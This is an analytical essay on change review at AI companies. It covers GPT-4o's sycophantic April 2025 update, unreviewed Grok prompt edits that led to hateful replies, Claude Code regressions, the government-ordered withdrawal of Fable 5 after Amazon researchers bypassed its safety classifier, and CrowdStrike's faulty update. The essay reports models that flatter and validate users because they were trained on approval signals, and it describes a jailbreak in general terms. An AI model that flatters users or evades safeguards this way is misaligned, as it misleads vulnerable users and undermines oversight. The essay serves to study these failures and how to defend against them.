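Reading a sample of answers can reveal a problem that no test measures, but it protects users only if the company acts on what the reader notices. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers sensed that something was wrong. Slow approval did not cause this failure or the one less than three weeks later, when someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without the review that xAI required.

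### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began the rollback. Free users had the older version by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The update therefore ran for about three days before the first fix and about five before the rollback ended.

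The flattery came from the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

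An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight and user approval the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering answer wins only if the main signal's weight falls below two-thirds. Now suppose two changes each lower that weight by 8 percentage points. Either one alone lowers it to 72%, and the honest answer still wins. Both together lower it to 64%, and training starts to favour the flattering answer. A reviewer who assessed each change separately would have had no reason to reject either.

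### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI tested the combined model. Its fixed sets of test questions gave generally good results, but none of the sets used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

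The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

This test had the same weakness as the training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers look preferable without being better. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

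Staged rollouts have the same limitation. The A/B test was in effect the first stage of one, and OpenAI widened the release because its measurements stayed good. Starting with a small group of users limits the harm only if someone is measuring the relevant behaviour or reading the complaints.

### The testers' doubts

Before each launch, OpenAI staff who know the company's rules for its models talk to the new version in sessions they call "vibe checks". The doubts about the April model came from these sessions.

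Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because engineers can measure a named problem before launch, and it is harder to dismiss than a vague unease.

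OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its testers' impressions, and it launched the model because trial users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". In the break-even formula, r is the chance that reviewers notice a harmful change multiplied by the chance that the company then stops it. If testers notice half of the harmful changes that pass the tests, but the company acts on only one warning in five, r is 10%. Such a company would gain more from acting on its current testers' warnings than from hiring better testers.

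Still, the decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Experienced testers may dislike any change in a model they know well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, including the good ones, their unease is weak evidence that a particular update is bad. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out fine.

But waiting would have done little harm, because the update did not fix a known flaw and a delay would mainly have postponed improvements to the model. Suppose only one such objection in five is right, and a bad update does a hundred times as much harm as a day's delay. It would then be worth waiting up to 20 days for a test that settled the question. OpenAI could probably have built a rough test for flattery in less time, since it had already started on one.

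OpenAI has since promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is someone's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release. It did not say who decides when testers and measurements disagree, or how strong a doubt must be to block a release.

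The promise will be hardest to keep when a safer model is less popular. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who objects to an update that increases use has to persuade colleagues who are working towards that goal.

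### A quick remedy and an imperfect rollback

OpenAI does not say who approved Sunday night's prompt change or how staff tested it. If the change had needed approval from a manager who was asleep until Monday, it might have taken effect ten hours later. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it only once a week, about 30 million would have used it in an average ten-hour period. Most would have received nothing worse than silly praise, but some might have been fragile or about to make a serious decision.

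A hurried prompt change can also go wrong, but the risk in this case was limited because staff could undo the change quickly and were about to withdraw the model anyway. A ten-minute review of the new lines by a second engineer would have been a sensible check, but the change should not have had to wait until morning.

The rollback restored a version with the same fault, although rolling back looked like the safe choice. OpenAI returned to GG, an update from late March, and described its answers as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

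The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot account for all of these cases, because it ran for only five days and the reporters describe harm throughout the spring and summer. The cases suggest that the versions OpenAI left running may have done more harm than the one it withdrew.

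In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users told it, and some people missed the old model badly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested and retired it from ChatGPT only in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Correcting a model's behaviour can therefore hurt some users, and a reviewer should weigh that harm. Popularity alone would have been a poor guide, however, because the April update had also been popular.

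### Grok in May: an edit without review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. These included a question about a baseball player's salary and one about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

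In the statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the edit bypassed its review of prompt changes and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier prompt and said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

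xAI did not name the person or explain how the edit got past the process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review was only a rule that staff were expected to follow, or whether software enforced it and someone found a way around. The remedies differ. In the first case the company has to build a control, and in the second it has to repair one.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders review them, although only after a change is live. Outside review had already worked once, with the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk and Trump. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying afterwards that "the system is working as it should". His assessment was too favourable, because the system had let one employee, acting alone, change a public chatbot's answers.

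Prompts are also only one way to steer a chatbot. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other adjustment. If a company controls prompt changes strictly but training loosely, its staff can easily avoid the stricter controls by changing the chatbot's behaviour through training.

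### Grok in July: old instructions return

Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, staff updated code that feeds into the Grok bot. The update unexpectedly brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

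To find the cause, xAI removed instructions and compared the results, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. It blamed three passages. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In hateful threads, Grok therefore produced more hatred. A reviewer could easily have approved the second and third passages, which look like ordinary advice on good conversation. Testing them on a few hateful threads would have been a better check than reading them.

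xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. In a single hour it repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times, according to Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, a letter from 16 members of Congress. Staff didn't need to know which instruction was at fault before they paused the bot. Pausing it also left part of the service running, since users could still talk to Grok privately, as KEYT reported.

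Not everyone accepted that the old code was the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Willison, an independent AI researcher, at first also suspected this deliberate change. He passed on an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could do this because small prompt changes don't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, training had left Grok with weak safeguards, and reviewing prompts could not have repaired them. xAI's account fits the timing well, but the weekend change and the training may both have contributed.

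The incident also exposed a gap in the measures xAI had announced in May. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend had never appeared in the published prompts. Staff updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from what Grok received. Willison recommended that xAI's software publish each new prompt automatically on release.

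xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the code update of 7 July. A reviewer may have approved it without realising that it changed the prompt at all. A gate that covers only edits to the prompt file would miss such a change. Software could instead assemble the complete text that the model will receive, compare it with the previous version after every code change, and send any difference to a person. In their letter, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked what checks xAI had actually put in place after May, and whether its tests had shown any signs of antisemitism before the July update.

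A week later xAI changed the prompt of its newest model, Grok 4, to fix two faults. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke, and it looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Willison noted that xAI published the new prompt lines and later had to extend one of them. A quick prompt fix may need a second attempt, so someone has to keep monitoring the model after the first.

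### Claude Code: three changes that passed review

Claude Code got worse even though nobody at Anthropic appears to have ignored a warning or avoided a review. Besides the word limits and the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, Anthropic's April 2026 account describes a change to how long the model thinks before it answers. On 4 March, staff lowered the default from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze at the high setting. In their tests, the medium setting gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits for most tasks. They announced the change to users inside the program, then reversed it on 7 April after complaints. The reviewers knew about the drawback but misjudged how much people would mind. Another reviewer with the same test results might well have agreed with them.

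The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation or reproduce the faults. Many employees were using a different version of the program than customers were, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. Anthropic was eventually able to find the causes because users sent in specific, repeatable examples.

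Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its own models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising, because an automated reviewer adds almost no delay. But the investigators already knew which change was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the same reviewer would flag good changes.

The company has since tightened its control of prompt changes, mostly through testing. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and engineers continue to test the effect of individual lines. New tools make prompt changes easier for people to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", during which staff watch for problems. The soak period delays the change but can produce new evidence about whether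 it is safe.

### Gates overruled and gates bypassed

| Change | What happened to the review | How the problem came to light | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | The employee asked nobody | Users read the prompt | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The company overruled testers' doubts | User feedback and internal monitoring | 3 days to the prompt change, 5 to the end of the rollback |
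| Grok, May 2025 | Someone circumvented it | Users posted the odd replies | Not stated |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not stated | Staff saw the replies | 16 hours |
| Claude Code thinking time, March 2026 | Staff accepted a known drawback | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Reviewers and tests missed it | User reports | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | Weeks of testing missed it | Broader tests | 4 days |

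None of the companies says that approval slowed a repair. Where they describe the delay, they spent much of it noticing the problem, finding the cause or completing the rollback. Faster approval would have helped little in the longest cases. The speed of approval mattered most for remedies that took minutes to prepare, such as OpenAI's prompt change and the decision to pause Grok.

The people in charge at OpenAI had useful information from the gate before they launched the GPT-4o update, but they made the wrong decision. Requiring two signatures for every change would not have stopped the update, because the company wanted to release it. At xAI in May, nobody had a chance to decide on the edit to Grok at the gate. A promise like OpenAI's to take testers' doubts seriously would not have stopped that edit, because no tester saw it.

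A company could make it harder to overrule its testers by letting them delay a launch for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while engineers try to turn their objection into a test. Leaders could still release the update afterwards, but they would have to record why. This delay suits updates that add improvements, but not urgent repairs to a safety classifier.

Anyone with access to the live system can ignore a policy that requires approval, so a company also needs a technical control to prevent bypassing. The release software can be set to refuse any prompt that lacks a second person's recorded approval, and cryptographic signatures can help enforce this. This control works only if nobody can edit the live prompt by another route. Even then, two people acting together could get a harmful change through, as could a senior manager who orders a subordinate to approve it.

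A strict control would also have blocked OpenAI's Sunday-night remedy if only one engineer had been awake. To avoid this, a company could keep a second approver on call for new wording and let one engineer alone pause a bot or restore an approved earlier prompt, with an automatic alert to colleagues. Under those rules, the person who edited Grok at 3:15 a.m. could have restored an old prompt but not written a new one. Old prompts can also do harm, as xAI found in July, so the company would have to remove discarded versions from the list of prompts that one engineer can restore alone.

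## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic could make the repairs to ChatGPT, Grok and Claude Code without asking anyone outside the company. But in June 2026, Anthropic needed the US government's agreement before it could put Claude Fable 5 back online with a corrected safety classifier. Anthropic had already switched the model off, so waiting for approval did not keep an unpatched system running, as it does when approval delays a patch for a live system.

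### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object.

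Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon shared its report with administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and told it to withdraw both models because of a national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own non-American employees. The company could not tell who was American, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m., according to Fortune (2026).

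Senior engineers travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### How much of the wait was engineering

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic has described the new classifier but has not said how long it took to build. Work on it could have begun almost immediately, because by Friday evening staff had reviewed a report that they believed was the basis for the order.

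In Anthropic's 2025 trial, staff built a classifier in under an hour, and the company's response plan allowed one to ten days for an ordinary adjustment. If the Fable 5 classifier took one to ten days, the other eight to 17 days were spent on something else. This is only a guess, because the earlier figures come from classifiers for a different danger.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of what followed. The engineers arrived wanting to prove they had already solved the problem and were only fine-tuning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that the changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved the result one after another. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports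 that on 27 June some agencies were satisfied but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.

So part of the delay was rework, which is hard to classify as either engineering or approval. The agencies may have caught a real weakness in the first version, or it may have been adequate already and their review only prolonged the delay. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither side appears to have published results for the version the agencies rejected.

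The order took 18 days to lift, far longer than it took to impose. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reports. One department could therefore stop the model in an afternoon, but several had to agree before it could return. Acting first and reviewing later is reasonable when a threat may be real and a mistake is easy to reverse, but this order wasn't easy to reverse. Officials could have limited the harm from a possible mistake by making the order expire after a few days unless they renewed it with evidence.

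### Two readings of the Amazon report

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The source didn't explain how the White House came to suspect this, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about the bypass.

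Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass and that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

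The Anthropic source who described Friday's call told Axios that the company had immediately asked for details so it could fix the problem. Both accounts may be partly true, since Anthropic could have asked for details, seen them and decided the bypass was too minor to justify withdrawing the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a "narrow potential jailbreak" used to find a few minor flaws that were already known. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

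A real bypass can give an attacker very little, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests and let through only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the company's view, every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached only into the margin or slightly beyond it, and not to the dangerous requests that the classifiers mainly exist to stop.

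Anthropic has the better evidence on the flaws in Amazon's report. It named the models it tested, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but the government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation.

Although weaker models can find the same flaws, the bypass might have drawn more out of a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that it exposed nothing unique to Mythos, but officials who had learned of it on Thursday night could hardly have been sure of that by Friday afternoon. As Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Anthropic itself had argued that Mythos, the underlying model, was too dangerous to release broadly. A precaution of a few days was therefore defensible. The case for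 extending it is weaker, especially since, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### What people lost while the model was off

Nobody could use Amazon's bypass on Fable 5 after Friday night, no matter how long the agencies took, so the daily loss in the break-even formula came from people being unable to use the model.

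Developers' automated work stopped mid-task, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, some of them Chinese. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days.

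The loss to defenders is more troubling. The Glasswing organisations went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access beyond the first group. These organisations had access so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The order that removed a possible danger from one system may therefore have left flaws in others open for longer. How much longer is unclear, because selected companies had been using an earlier Mythos model since April and Anthropic said that the order didn't affect its other models.

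The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was also a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from these organisations, since Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. Only the fear that foreign intelligence services might obtain Mythos could justify that part of the order.

### If the old version had stayed live

An invented example shows how the balance would have changed if the government had let Fable 5 keep running with its original classifier while the agencies reviewed the new one. In the example, users lose 4 units a day without the model. Anthropic's first attempt at a new classifier stops 80% of attacks that use the bypass, and its false alarms cause a loss of 0.5 units a day. The table gives the total loss over 18 days for three guesses at how much harm the open flaw does.

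| What users have for 18 days | Flaw costs 0.1 a day | Flaw costs 10 a day | Flaw costs 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old version | 2 | 180 | 1,800 |
| The first new classifier | 9 | 45 | 369 |
| No model | 72 | 72 | 72 |

If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the first column applies and the old version should have stayed up. If the flaw was extremely dangerous, as in the last column, switching the model off was right. In the middle column, the first attempt at a classifier is the best option, although it lets a fifth of the attacks through.

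In that middle case, it would be a serious mistake to keep the old version running until every agency was satisfied with the new classifier. The loss would be 10 units for each day of discussion, compared with 2.5 with the imperfect classifier in place. The agencies should let the first version of the classifier go live at once and ask for improvements afterwards.

Installing the first new classifier would have been a tightening change if the old version had still been running. But the model was off, so releasing the classifier meant turning the model back on, which is a loosening change. This made the agencies' caution about an imperfect fix more reasonable.

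Switching the model off also affected who had a reason to hurry. Anthropic was losing business every day, while officials risked blame for an attack if they approved too early and much less if they waited. If the old version had stayed available, officials who believed it was dangerous would have had a strong reason to decide quickly.

### What the new classifier does

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This is a good result for the reported technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones.

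The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the benefit. That benefit was small by the company's account, because the bypass only gave access to routine defensive work.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. For the requests in Amazon's report, the change may therefore have had more effect on which model answered than on what an attacker could learn. The change would matter more if someone extended the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

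### Loosening the biology safeguards

Anthropic was slow to make the opposite kind of change. On 7 August, it released an update that cut Fable 5's biology diversions by about 85%. By then, users had been subject to the broad block for about 40 days, not counting the suspension.

The risk justified the slow pace. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic made no such claim about the Amazon bypass. By then Opus 5, a capable model, was answering the diverted questions, so keeping the block for a few more weeks was a modest drawback, worth accepting to check a change that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

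Even after those weeks, Anthropic loosened only part of the block. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to open these subjects to approved researchers first. The government did something similar in June, when it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations before lifting the controls on Fable 5. Loosening restrictions for known users first limits the harm if the change is a mistake, and shortens the wait for the people with the most to gain.

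The 85% figure measures convenience, not safety. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research questions, but its announcement doesn't give the share of these questions that the classifier misses, which is the number a reviewer would most need when deciding whether to approve the loosening.

If the classifier had made the opposite error and let weapons questions through, 40 days would have been indefensible. Anthropic would have had to restrict the model's answers within hours, even if that caused many false alarms, and work out the exceptions later. It did the same at launch, blocking nearly everything first and allowing harmless uses afterwards.

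### A scale for deciding what is urgent

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and gives a jailbreak four scores.

| Component | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
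| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it |

The sum of the scores determines the level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff cannot lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

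Anthropic illustrates the first component with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have been serious. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. Severity can therefore change while a fix waits for approval, falling if other tools gain the same ability or rising if the jailbreak technique leaks. A company should recheck its rating after a few days.

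The scale wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass gave an attacker no new capability and would rate CJS-0, since a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. Officials could have disputed that zero. But both sides would at least have known what to test, and comparing Fable 5 with other models on the reported flaws need not take 18 days. A company scoring jailbreaks of its own product also has a reason to score them low, and the rule that staff can only raise the result doesn't help if the component scores are too low. An outside body such as CAISI could score the most disputed cases.

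The scale also determines how fast Anthropic responds, and the company has promised immediate preliminary mitigations for the most severe class. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This is a sensible way to handle the Friday case, because someone would be on duty to read the report and Anthropic could act on a serious finding before it had a complete fix.

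The promise covers very few cases, though. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Most of the difficult decisions about delay concern jailbreaks a level or two below that. The time limit also starts when the company confirms the severity, so confirmation becomes a kind of approval, and a slow confirmation would defeat the purpose of the promise.

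Anthropic has separately promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. Testing them after release would add a check without delay, but if officials expect to finish testing before release, an urgent repair could have to wait for the same agencies as in June, this time while the model is running.

### Holding back new models

By November 2026 Anthropic was holding models back on its own initiative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a model's danger depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's disclosure that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The classifiers were "not yet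 at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5's biology safeguards, launching early with a very broad block because waiting would have delayed the model's benefits by weeks or months. A broad block makes up for a classifier that can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. It helps less against attackers who can disguise harmful requests as harmless, and those attackers gain more from a more capable model if they succeed. This may be why the company chose to wait in November, although the reasoning isn't explicit in the quoted passage.

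During a pause before release, nobody can exploit known flaws in the new model, and nobody has built their work around it yet. Users go without the improvements, and the company may lose customers, but engineers use the time to improve the classifiers. In June, by contrast, some of the delay came from agencies deciding whether to accept work that Anthropic thought it had finished.

But Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough, and it will be under commercial pressure to decide soon. Amodei has suggested that Congress could let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. The centre would be most useful before release, when it could take a few weeks to decide without leaving a flaw open to exploitation or interrupting anyone's access. To review repairs to a model already in use, it would need staff available at weekends.

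## Fast updates that did the damage: CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and malicious software packages

The slow return of Fable 5 kept people from a useful model. Fast releases have also done great harm, because an update was faulty or because an attacker had written part of it.

### CrowdStrike: one file to every customer

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. Falcon's sensor, the program on each customer's machine, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Running there lets the sensor monitor what every other program does and makes it hard for intruders to switch off. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine instead of one program.

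In 2024 CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own employees, then to volunteer customers and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which describe the latest attack methods, skipped all these stages. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, explained at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing (*An Outage Strikes*, 2025) that threats sometimes change minute by minute, so the company sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day, each to all customers in one session. It didn't treat the rules as code because they were only configuration data.

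CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every test put a wildcard (a setting that accepts any value) in the 21st field, so the sensor never read that input. The first four rules of this type, released in March and April, also had a wildcard in that field.

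On Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The validator, a program that checks rules before release, had compared them with a definition that specified 21 inputs, and passed them. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st input from a list of only 20, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the file went out at 04:09 UTC and staff withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. One insurer put the losses at $5.4 billion.

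CrowdStrike withdrew the file just over an hour after releasing it, but this protected only machines that had not yet received it. The others had it on their disks and couldn't start properly, so at first someone had to go to each machine, reboot it and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. An AI company that ships a model to customers' devices could face the same problem.

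### Would an approver have caught it?

A human approver probably would not have caught the fault. Meyers testified that staff had followed the company's process and that the update had "tested as clean or good". An approver would have seen that the update had passed a validator the company had trusted for a decade, and that four earlier rules of the same type had worked. That person would also have had 10 to 12 updates to approve each day, or about 4,000 a year. The new rule matched its definition, so finding the fault meant comparing the definition with sensor code that had shipped five months earlier, which few people would do for a routine update.

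A reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the problem in February. Staff had chosen the test data by hand, including the wildcard for the last field, and a colleague might have asked why no test used a real value there. In a one-time review, someone could also have asked why rules that run in the kernel go to every customer at the same moment. The danger was already known. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates in steps.

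A staged release would almost certainly have contained the damage, because the sensor failed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one machine in a thousand and waited half an hour, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and other customers would have received the new rules 30 minutes late. Running the actual file on even one test machine would probably have exposed the fault.

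A staged rollout is well suited to catching this kind of fault because a crash is sudden and easy to measure, unlike the flattery that OpenAI's A/B test rewarded. But a crashed machine may be unable to report an error, so the people monitoring the rollout also have to check for machines that stop reporting.

The company's repairs were mostly technical.

| Change | Timing | What it would have done in this case |
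|---|---|---|
| Build tools check that the number of inputs matches | In use from 27 July | Revealed the mismatch before the sensor shipped |
| The sensor checks the length of the list before reading it | Added 25 July, with wide release due by 9 August | Prevented the crash |
| Tests put a real value in every field | Reported on 6 August | Exposed the fault during development |
| The validator rejects rules that need more inputs than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August | Blocked the file |
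| Staff test every new rule, not just the first of each type | Reported on 6 August | Probably exposed the crash |
| Rules go out in stages, with a pause after each | Reported on 6 August | Limited the crash to the first group |
| Customers choose when to receive rules | Reported on 6 August | Spared those who chose to wait |

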